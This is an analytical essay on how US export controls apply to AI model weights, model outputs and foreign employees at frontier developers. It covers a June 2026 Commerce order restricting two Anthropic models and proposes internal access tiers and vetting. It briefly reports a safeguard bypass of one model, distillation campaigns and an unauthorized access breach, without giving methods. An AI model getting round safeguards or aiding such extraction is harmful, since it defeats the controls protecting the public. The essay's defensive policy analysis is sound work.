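Unpublished weights that fall under the EAR should now be EAR99 unless another entry describes them. An American developer would then normally need no license to give them to a foreign employee, with the usual exceptions, such as an employee who still works for an organization on the Entity List. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company with an is-informed letter, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026.

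Removing the entry also reopens the question of how to classify weights. BIS had put them in group E, for technology, and evidently thought that giving them to a foreign employee could be a deemed export, since it would otherwise have had no reason to exempt employees. Without the entry, a company could argue that weights are more like object code, because a machine produces them, another machine runs them, and a person who opens the file sees only numbers. If that is right, giving them to a foreign employee in the United States is not a deemed export, because the definition in *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* expressly excludes object code.

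The comparison between weights and object code is good but incomplete. Researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and a rival could use them to develop a competing system. Someone who can only run an ordinary program learns much less about how to build another one. A developer that relied on the object code argument would also be betting that BIS had changed its mind about the classification, when BIS may only have wanted to get rid of an unpopular rule.

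### Answers as controlled technology

Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that a model's answers can be controlled even if the model itself is unrestricted. The EAR define technology, and the ITAR define technical data, by what the information is needed for, regardless of who or what produced it. On their reading, if an engineer's written instructions for making a controlled part need a license, the same instructions from a model need one too.

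Khawam and Schnabel tested whether models can produce ITAR technical data. The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert who had previously analyzed ITAR classifications for DDTC, and questioned public models from four leading US developers about several categories of defense articles. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to bypass the models' safeguards.

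The test shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure its size. Nobody built anything from the answers to see whether they were accurate, and the institute didn't disclose which categories it tested, to keep others from using the results as a guide. An expert's view that something is probably technical data is also weaker than a DDTC ruling.

Models learn largely from public text, and published information is outside both sets of rules. Khawam and Schnabel accept that this exempts many answers, but give three reasons why it doesn't exempt all. A model can combine scattered facts, or go beyond them, and produce something that no publication contains. Under the ITAR, information enters the public domain only through particular routes, such as libraries and bookstores, so a fact from an obscure website may not qualify. And an answer to one user doesn't count as published merely because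 anyone could have asked the same question.

The first reason is the most important and the hardest to apply. If an answer lists ten published facts, each fact remains outside the EAR, but it is much less clear whether the list becomes controlled technology because a model chose those facts and put them in a useful order. The word "required" narrows the EAR further. Many entries cover only the know-how that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance, so an answer could save an engineer weeks of work without containing any of it.

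If a model's answer is controlled, Khawam and Schnabel think the exporter is the company that developed and deployed the model, because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. Civil liability doesn't require intent, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model. They also doubt that a public service can comply, because it often can't verify who or where its users are, and classifying one answer can take an expert hours. When they wrote, neither BIS nor DDTC had given authoritative guidance.

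That difficulty is smaller inside a company, because the employer knows who is asking and can establish their nationality. But the answers may be more sensitive, because an unreleased model can be more capable than the public one and may not have its safeguards yet. Khawam and Schnabel recommend a technology control plan that includes logs of how staff use internal models, as well as the usual screening and training.

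### A weapons-related evaluation before release

The risk is greatest for people who test models for dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer is testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, and one of the testers is an Indian citizen on an H-1B visa. The testers put technical questions to a version without the usual safeguards, because they would learn little about its abilities from refusals.

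The better the model performs, the more likely the company is to break the law by testing it. Vague or wrong answers from a model that knows very little create no export problem. A good answer may contain technical data under the ITAR, which the company may not show to any foreign employee without authorization. The EAR might also cover an answer about dual-use equipment or materials, and whether the company needed a license would then depend on the control list entry and how it treats India.

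The company can't classify an answer before the model produces it, and the tester will probably have read it before an expert can review it. A license application normally describes particular technology, which is hard to do when the purpose of the work is to find out what the model can produce.

One solution is to let only US persons read the raw answers in the few subjects where controlled information is likely. The Indian tester could still design the method, run the software and analyze the scores. A score of 7 out of 10 shows how well the model did but not how to make anything. But the company would have to keep the transcripts in a restricted folder and make sure nobody pasted answers from them into the team's chat.

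This arrangement also hurts safety. Few people have the expertise to judge such answers, and some of them are foreign nationals. An overly cautious developer may leave its best specialist out of the test, and one that ignores the issue may commit a violation each time the specialist reads a transcript. Guidance from DDTC and BIS on evaluations would help more than another general warning that outputs can be controlled.

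### Using a model without receiving a copy

Most employees who use an unreleased model never get its weights. They type a prompt, and a server runs the model and returns text. If the text is uncontrolled, the remaining question is whether using the model counts as exporting it.

Three advisory opinions from BIS suggest that providing remote access isn't an export. In 2009 BIS advised that a company selling computing power over a network was not exporting to its customers, because the company sent them no hardware or software. A program that customers had to download could still be an export. In 2011 BIS advised that a cloud provider was not the exporter of data that its customers stored, so the provider didn't need deemed export licenses for foreign administrators who might see that data. In 2014 it took a similar view of software that customers used remotely without receiving a copy.

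The 2011 opinion is about employees, but it is the least useful of the three to an AI company. The cloud provider was not responsible because the data belonged to its customers. A frontier developer owns its model and decides which of its staff can open the files, so it can't claim that someone else is the exporter. The opinions on remote use fit better because an employee who sends prompts, like a customer of an online service, receives no copy of the model.

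The exemption for object code supports the same conclusion, because sending prompts to a model doesn't reveal its weights or training code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay on Anthropic's Fable model argues that prompts release nothing, but it is discussing the model, while Khawam and Schnabel are concerned with the content of the answers. Both can be right, because a foreign employee could use a model lawfully and still receive an answer containing controlled technology.

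Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled where model weights were stored, imposed no new restrictions on remote use through apps or programming interfaces. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted people around the world to keep using advanced American models in these ways.

The difference between using a model and holding it depends on how much data the interface lets out. Under the security guidelines in AGORA's text, companies storing weights abroad had to limit the output rate of every interface that gave access to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface. For a model with 1 trillion weights stored at two bytes each, the six-month threshold is about 127 kilobytes per second. One person reading answers uses a tiny fraction of this, but an engineer copying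 files from the server could easily exceed it. BIS never enforced the guidelines, but a developer can do the same calculation for its own internal tools.

### The objection from distillation

Distillation makes the comparison with object code less convincing, because using a model can help someone build a competitor more than running an ordinary program usually does. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, and the new model acquires some of the existing model's abilities. The developer doesn't need access to the existing model's weights. A foreign company that collects enough answers from an American model may therefore get part of what a control on weights was supposed to withhold.

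A bill in Congress would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help counter foreign campaigns to copy US frontier models through distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor complained that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

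BIS had already accounted for distillation in 4E091. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to count the computing used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to count the computing used to train it. Suppose a company spent 2 × 10²⁵ operations training a new model, a third of them on answers from a closed model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ to train. The new model would count as at least 2.2 × 10²⁶ and fall under the entry, although its own training was well below the threshold.

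The Bureau of Industry and Security recognized that training a model on another model's answers can transfer capability. It responded by controlling the weights of the model trained on the answers, but not the answers. This fits the legal definitions, because uncontrolled answers about cooking or tax law don't become controlled technology when someone trains a model on them.

Distillation is therefore a better argument for changing the law than for reading the present law more broadly. It also requires a great many answers from the model, and a company can notice when an employee's account starts requesting millions of them. Limits on volume would address this risk more directly than a nationality test, and would apply equally to a US citizen collecting answers for a rival.

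### The Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access by foreign persons under ECRA, so BIS could require a license even if no one received a copy of anything. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent computing power on advanced chips they aren't allowed to buy. If it became law, BIS would still have to decide which uses to restrict, and no entry on the control list now names model weights.

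The rule that removed 4E091 aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on chips and servers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule has "remote access" in its title, but it is not a control on using AI models. BIS refers to AI throughout as "super intelligence", following an executive order.

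The rule controls the chips. A company needs a license to export advanced chips, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across linked data centers. That equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each, or fewer chips if they are more powerful. The control list's strictest chip category begins at a rating of 4,800. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

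The Bureau of Industry and Security makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies that meet the bureau's reporting requirements are exempt from this license requirement.

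The restrictions on data centers depend on where the customer company is based, not on an individual's citizenship. The November rule doesn't require a license when a Chinese engineer at an American developer in San Francisco sends prompts to an unreleased model in a Texas data center, because no chip leaves the country and the computing power goes to an American company.

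## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed by letter a license requirement for access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign person in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a Chinese engineer there would have needed a license to send either model a single prompt. The department relaxed the requirement on June 26 and lifted it on June 30.

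### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched the two models on June 9. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for the general public, with extra safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release publicly, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). The company was also on bad terms with the administration. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

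At 1:15 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. They cited national security but did not explain the concern, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times story republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, he required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or transfer of the models, including deemed exports, to any destination or any "foreign person". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes the wording. Because this was an is-informed letter, the requirement took effect at once. Lutnick warned of prompt criminal and civil penalties.

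That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic and most newspapers wrote of "foreign nationals", which caused some confusion about green card holders. The New York Times reported that the restrictions covered them. It quoted Chris McGuire, a technology official in the Biden administration, who found it absurd that the government let companies export AI chips to China but cut Canadian green card holders off from American models. But Lutnick had used the EAR's term, "foreign person", which excludes green card holders, and Harvard Law Review reads the letter that way. McGuire's comparison still applies to a Canadian on a work visa. A rumor spread that one of Anthropic's best-known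 researchers had lost access because of his nationality, but according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, he had a green card and was exempt.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter gave one reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get to use the models. He didn't explain how that might happen. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said that another company had reported a way around the safeguards and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

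The other company was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, called Amazon a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and told The New York Times that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

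The government's worry appeared reasonable. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have been close to the model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for the public. A foreign intelligence service would have needed only an ordinary account and one working bypass of those safeguards. Mayer Brown's legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) doubts much of the order's legal basis but accepts that public reports of what the models could do gave the fear of diversion some factual support.

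Anthropic didn't deny that someone might have found a bypass, but it disputed how much the bypass mattered. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic thought perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer at present, so it aimed to keep any bypass narrow or expensive and to catch the people using it. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a frontier model. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

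Several government officials told The New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's top model had the same abilities. The newspaper also reported that the Commerce Department's own tests of Fable had raised no significant concerns. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He told the committee that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He added that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is responsible for the technical assessment of models. An outsider would need to see that assessment to judge how serious the bypass was.

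Both sides were arguing about outside users who might get past the public model's safeguards. That problem has little to do with a German or Indian researcher at Anthropic, who may work on the model before it has any safeguards. The order seems to have covered foreign employees because "foreign person" is the standard term in a deemed export control, not because officials suspected them of anything.

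### Two legal grounds that fit badly

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

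Some lawyers thought this might be enough. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the framework at least plausible on its face. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, took the government's side, arguing that the rules have long covered software and know-how as well as goods, and that a frontier model, with its civilian and military uses, is exactly what Congress and BIS wrote them to cover.

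The most obvious mismatch was that Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from any country, including, for example, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The government could answer that a narrower order would have been useless because a Chinese officer could open an account under a Canadian name. That argument is reasonable for customers but weaker for employees, whose passports Anthropic could have checked.

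It was also unclear what the controlled item was. The EAR control technology because it is needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick named no such item. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Rozenshtein suggested that the models' answers might qualify if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

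The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was already in wide use. This defense looks weak because the public could use Fable 5 but never received a copy of it, and Mythos 5 was never open to everyone.

Lawyers also doubted that sending prompts to a model on a server releases any technology, but some employees do more than send prompts. The Harvard Law Review essay sets aside employees who work directly with the weights, and Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the small number of foreign Anthropic staff who worked with the weights, and weakest for customers, who were the reason for the order. Employees who only sent prompts were in much the same legal position as customers.

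On June 18, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, section 4817 requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other developers' models had the same abilities, and whether the department planned to send those developers similar letters.

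Kessler confirmed at the July hearing that the letter had gone through no interagency review. He said none was required, because an is-informed letter doesn't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license decision does. That may be right for section 744.22, but the House members had asked about ECRA. The order shut out every foreign employee of a company, yet it got less review from outside BIS than one engineer's license application ordinarily does.

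Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS had already often used is-informed letters to restrict chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, and had sometimes followed them with public rules. Mayer Brown proposes a more open approach for models, in which BIS could describe the technical features it is concerned about in a temporary control list entry under the code 0Y521. Every developer could then check its own models against the entry.

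### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

A lawsuit filed on June 23 might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. It sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA. It also argued that the model counted as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from control under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But Lutnick relied on ECRA, which has no such protection, so the company would have had to show why the protection applied.

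Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful. A ruling for Legion might not have helped Anthropic's staff much, because Legion only used the model remotely and never handled its weights.

### How the controls came off

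Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, on June 26, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organizations as US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as citing "significant progress" in the talks and reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

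The second letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5. For the next four days, an Indian researcher at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, even though it was the version with more safeguards. The order of release makes more sense as a decision about users, since Lutnick started with organizations he could name and left the model with an enormous public audience until last.

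On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, lists three commitments Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. None of them concerns the nationality or vetting of its staff. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

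| Person in the United States | June 12 to 26 | June 26 to 30 | After June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green card holder | No license needed | No license needed | No license needed |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic | License for both models | License for Fable 5 only | No license needed |
| Foreign employee of a listed partner | License for both models | License for Fable 5 only | No license needed |
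| Any other foreign person | License for both models | License for both models | No license needed |

The table shows what the letters required. In practice, at first nobody outside Anthropic could use either model, whatever their nationality, because the company had switched both off.

### Eighteen days for foreign employees

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for two and a half. The company could have applied for licenses, and Lutnick's letter explained how. But BIS took an average of 62 days to review applications in fiscal 2025. An application filed on June 12 would probably still have been pending in August, so negotiating with Lutnick was much faster.

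It is hard to say how much work the order stopped. Foreign staff could still use Anthropic's older models, so someone improving an existing product may have lost little. People training, testing or securing the two new models had more to lose. Albergotti reports that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals, but the company doesn't publish a number, and there is little public reporting on how teams reorganized their work. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* describes employees debating the government's motives. One asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?" That employee seems to have been worried about the company as a whole rather than foreigners in particular.

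Three days into the shutdown, Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic's technical staff were by then talking to officials almost every day, and any foreign person on the team could discuss the model but not access it. It is unclear how much this slowed the repair, but foreign employees were among the first to regain access.

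The order restricted staff more than the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which had largely exempted an American developer's permanent employees. Under the June 12 letter, a British engineer at Anthropic needed a license to use Fable 5, even for help with a spreadsheet.

Employers that bought access from Anthropic had a similar problem. Even a company that had never exported anything could face a deemed export question about a programmer's coding assistant. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised employers to check whether foreign employees and contractors could reach the models through office applications, coding tools or automated workflows, and to keep records of when access stopped and which model replaced it.

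### Sorting people by nationality in an afternoon

Anthropic shut out American users too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality, according to its later account in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have stopped most use from abroad, but not use by a French student in Boston, whose name, payment card and location don't establish citizenship.

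An employer knows much more about its staff, but perhaps not enough to act on an order received at 5:21 on a Friday. Visa petitions and I-9 forms give only partial information and may not show who has since received a green card. Only a company that had already asked its staff whether they had protected status would have had a usable list.

It would then have needed a second list, of every route to the model. An employee may use a new model through a chat window, a coding tool and an automated test that runs overnight under a shared account, and removing them from the first leaves the other two open. A company with both lists ready could probably cut off its foreign staff within hours and let everyone else keep working. Otherwise, the safe choice is to turn the model off for the whole team, especially under threat of criminal penalties.

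Rushing to decide which employees to bar can also break employment law. A manager who took "foreign national" literally would have locked out green card holders and refugees. The order did not cover them, and the ban on citizenship discrimination generally protects them.

The June 26 letter avoided the problem of sorting employees by approving employers instead of individuals. A listed power company, for example, could let its whole staff use Mythos 5 without checking anyone's citizenship. The passage that Axios quotes sets no test for individual employees. Two weeks earlier the government had treated every foreign person as a risk, and now it relied on the organization to manage that risk. This approach is much easier to administer, but it does nothing to stop an insider at an approved organization.

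### Foreign researchers at other companies

Officials had already considered a general ban. The Information reported that industry objections had kept it out of the June 2 executive order, and that report made the Anthropic letter look to other developers like a possible first step. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), relaying The Information's account, describes a message that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent to staff that weekend. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He also said the company was still trying to work out what the action meant for everyone else.

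Albergotti went further, writing that if this was the new policy, developing frontier models could become unprofitable or even illegal, given how many foreigners work on them. "Illegal" is too strong, because the letter required licenses rather than banning the work. But a license requirement without published criteria could halt a project for months if it applied to a large part of the research team.

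The administration's position was inconsistent. About a week before the letter, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. That help could include "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security. Vetting makes sense only if some people will pass it and keep their access, but under the June 12 letter, foreign nationals could get access only through a license review.

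At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models. Until then, he pointed companies to the June executive order, which lets developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that developers had now seen the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they ignored the voluntary process. When Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked about BIS's policies, Kessler said that more regulation doesn't equal more national security. In the exchanges that S&P Global reports, he was discussing public releases and did not propose a rule on foreign employees. A letter like the one in June would also cover foreign employees unless BIS wrote it more carefully.

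OpenAI had already accepted a similar arrangement. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 at the government's request first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips set no terms for a developer's foreign staff. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Developers trying to predict the next restriction on their employees may therefore have to watch more than one agency. BIS can still send another is-informed letter to Anthropic or any other company, and the requirement would again apply as soon as the letter arrived.

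## Setting internal access rules at a frontier AI developer

BIS can send another letter at any time, and an unprepared developer would again have one afternoon to work out which employees can access a model and how. Chip and aerospace companies answer these questions in advance with a technology control plan. In July 2026, about a week after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, Khawam and Schnabel proposed in Just Security that frontier developers do the same.

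### A control plan for models

Khawam and Schnabel would keep the six elements that BIS looks for in any plan but change what the company records. A hardware company logs who opened which file, which works because someone can classify a controlled drawing and lock the folder before anyone opens it. A model's answer doesn't exist until an employee asks for it, so a log of opened files wouldn't show it. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees type and what the model returns. This log should deter misuse and help the company detect violations, and the company would need it to make a voluntary disclosure.

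The proposal doesn't address the risk that the log itself could lead to an export. If an answer contains controlled technology, so does its log entry, and anyone who reads the entry receives the technology. For example, giving a controlled answer to a US citizen is not an export, but if a German security analyst then reviews the entry, the company may have made an export to Germany. The company should encrypt flagged entries and decide in advance who may open them.

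The vetting is light for most staff and gets stricter as access becomes more dangerous, following the way the government already grades its own jobs. For the most sensitive roles, the Just Security article suggests adapting SEAD-4, the guidelines that federal agencies use to decide who gets a security clearance. These weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, among other factors. Citizens can be financially vulnerable too, which is a reason to vet them as well, although the article is about foreign employees.

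Khawam and Schnabel would still have the company exclude some Chinese employees from tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers. Such an answer may turn out to be ITAR technical data, which the State Department won't normally authorize for Chinese nationals. This restriction is far smaller than the June order, because a Chinese engineer would lose access only to these tests and could still use the model to write code.

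The exclusion can't catch everything, since an ordinary question about turbine cooling might produce technical data. The proposal relies on access tiers and logs to manage the remaining risk. In their earlier Just Security article, the same two writers argued that regulators shouldn't demand zero failures from developers, because users can get around any filter. Until the agencies accept that argument, a single controlled answer can still be a violation if it reaches an employee who isn't authorized to receive it.

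### Who should do the vetting

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, contains a more detailed scheme for grading staff. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that the research organization RAND published in 2024. A developer at that level could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It credits senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI with contributions but does not claim their endorsement.

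Under the draft, the company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job is to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. Even at the lowest level, employees fill in a private version of the SF-86, the long background form for government clearances. At level 3, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Level 4 adds interviews with employees and their references, and a requirement to give notice of travel. Level 5 employees look after the model weights, and some of their restrictions continue after they leave the company.

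Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies rescreen employees every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if monitoring finds something. A deemed export license typically lasts two years, and the government reviews the resume only when someone applies. The draft is therefore better suited to employees whose circumstances change after they join. It also demands much more of ordinary staff than the Just Security proposal does, and a developer that isn't aiming for SL5 would have trouble justifying making its receptionist fill out an SF-86.

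A company can call a candidate's references but can't check intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether any company could reach Security Level 5 (SL5) without government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program that would cover personnel security as well as hardware, software and buildings.

The administration's offer to help with vetting comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, a deadline that passed on October 3. The partnerships "may include" vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint attack exercises. The memorandum sets no criteria for passing the vetting and provides no way to appeal. It also creates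 no rights enforceable against the government, so an engineer who lost access because of a mistaken federal recommendation would need another legal ground to challenge it.

It isn't clear how far this has gone. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes a December NSA statement that foreign intelligence services are targeting AI companies' "models, research, and people." The agency said it was working with the companies on defense, but the quoted passages don't mention vetting employees.

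The NSA may also want a stricter check for cryptography. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), it is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists security clearances for sensitive work among the possible rules. Clearances generally go only to US citizens, so a green card holder, who can read any controlled technology without a license, could lose access to this work. The requirement would not affect a Chinese engineer working on anything else.

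### What the developers have disclosed

The three leading US developers have published general principles and a few specific measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorize access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Its published security standard at the time did not commit the company to stopping sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, calls for restricting access by job function and operational need. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, uses RAND's levels to set how well the company should protect a model, with higher levels for more dangerous abilities, but these levels do not determine which employees get access.

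More recent details come mostly from the press. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk, but that statement doesn't show how many people can copy a model's weights.

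These measures limit access by role, approval or location, not by nationality, so on paper a Chinese citizen and a US citizen in the same job have the same access. The companies may apply other, unpublished rules, for example where they hold a deemed export license.

*Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed US immigration policy among the risk factors in its stock market filing. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) describes a broader warning that government actions could cost the company revenue and disrupt its business.

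The same filing contains a better argument about access. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote that people have tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expects more attempts. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. A nationality check would not catch an applicant with a convincing false US identity or an honest American who comes under pressure later.

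### Four kinds of access at one developer

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has 3,000 employees, 900 of them foreign persons. It has trained a model that it won't release for several months. The weights are EAR99, and BIS hasn't sent the company a letter. The company sorts access into four tiers by the harm someone could do with it.

| Access | Who may enter | Check beforehand | Log | When a license might be needed |
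|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the internal model | Anyone whose job calls for it | Legal status and restricted-party lists | Prompts and answers, with software flagging controlled subjects | Rarely, mainly if an answer contains controlled technology |
| Use with safeguards removed | 150 people, named by project | Interview about foreign contacts, outside jobs and finances | The same, and a colleague reviews a sample every week | If the project is likely to produce technology that needs a license for the employee's country |
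| Hazardous-capability evaluations | 30 named testers, with only US persons reading raw answers on weapons | The same interview, and training on controlled answers | Full transcripts, and a record of everyone who opens them | For any foreign person who would read ITAR data, and for some who would read EAR technology |
| Copying of weights | Eight custodians, with two people approving each copy | Detailed questionnaire, references and yearly rescreening | Both approvers, the reason, the destination and the amount of data | Not normally inside the United States |

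**Ordinary use.** This tier covers everyone from accountants to researchers, so the check has to be light. Reviewing the log takes the most work. If 3,000 employees each send 50 prompts a day on 250 working days, the company records 37.5 million prompts a year. If software flags one in a thousand and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the review takes 3,125 hours, or between one and two full-time jobs. Having an export control expert classify every flagged answer would take far longer, so the reviewer should send the expert only the few that look like real technical data.

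Contractors need individual accounts too, since a plan that covers only employees would have missed a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. According to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through access meant for an outside contractor, on the day Anthropic launched a limited release.

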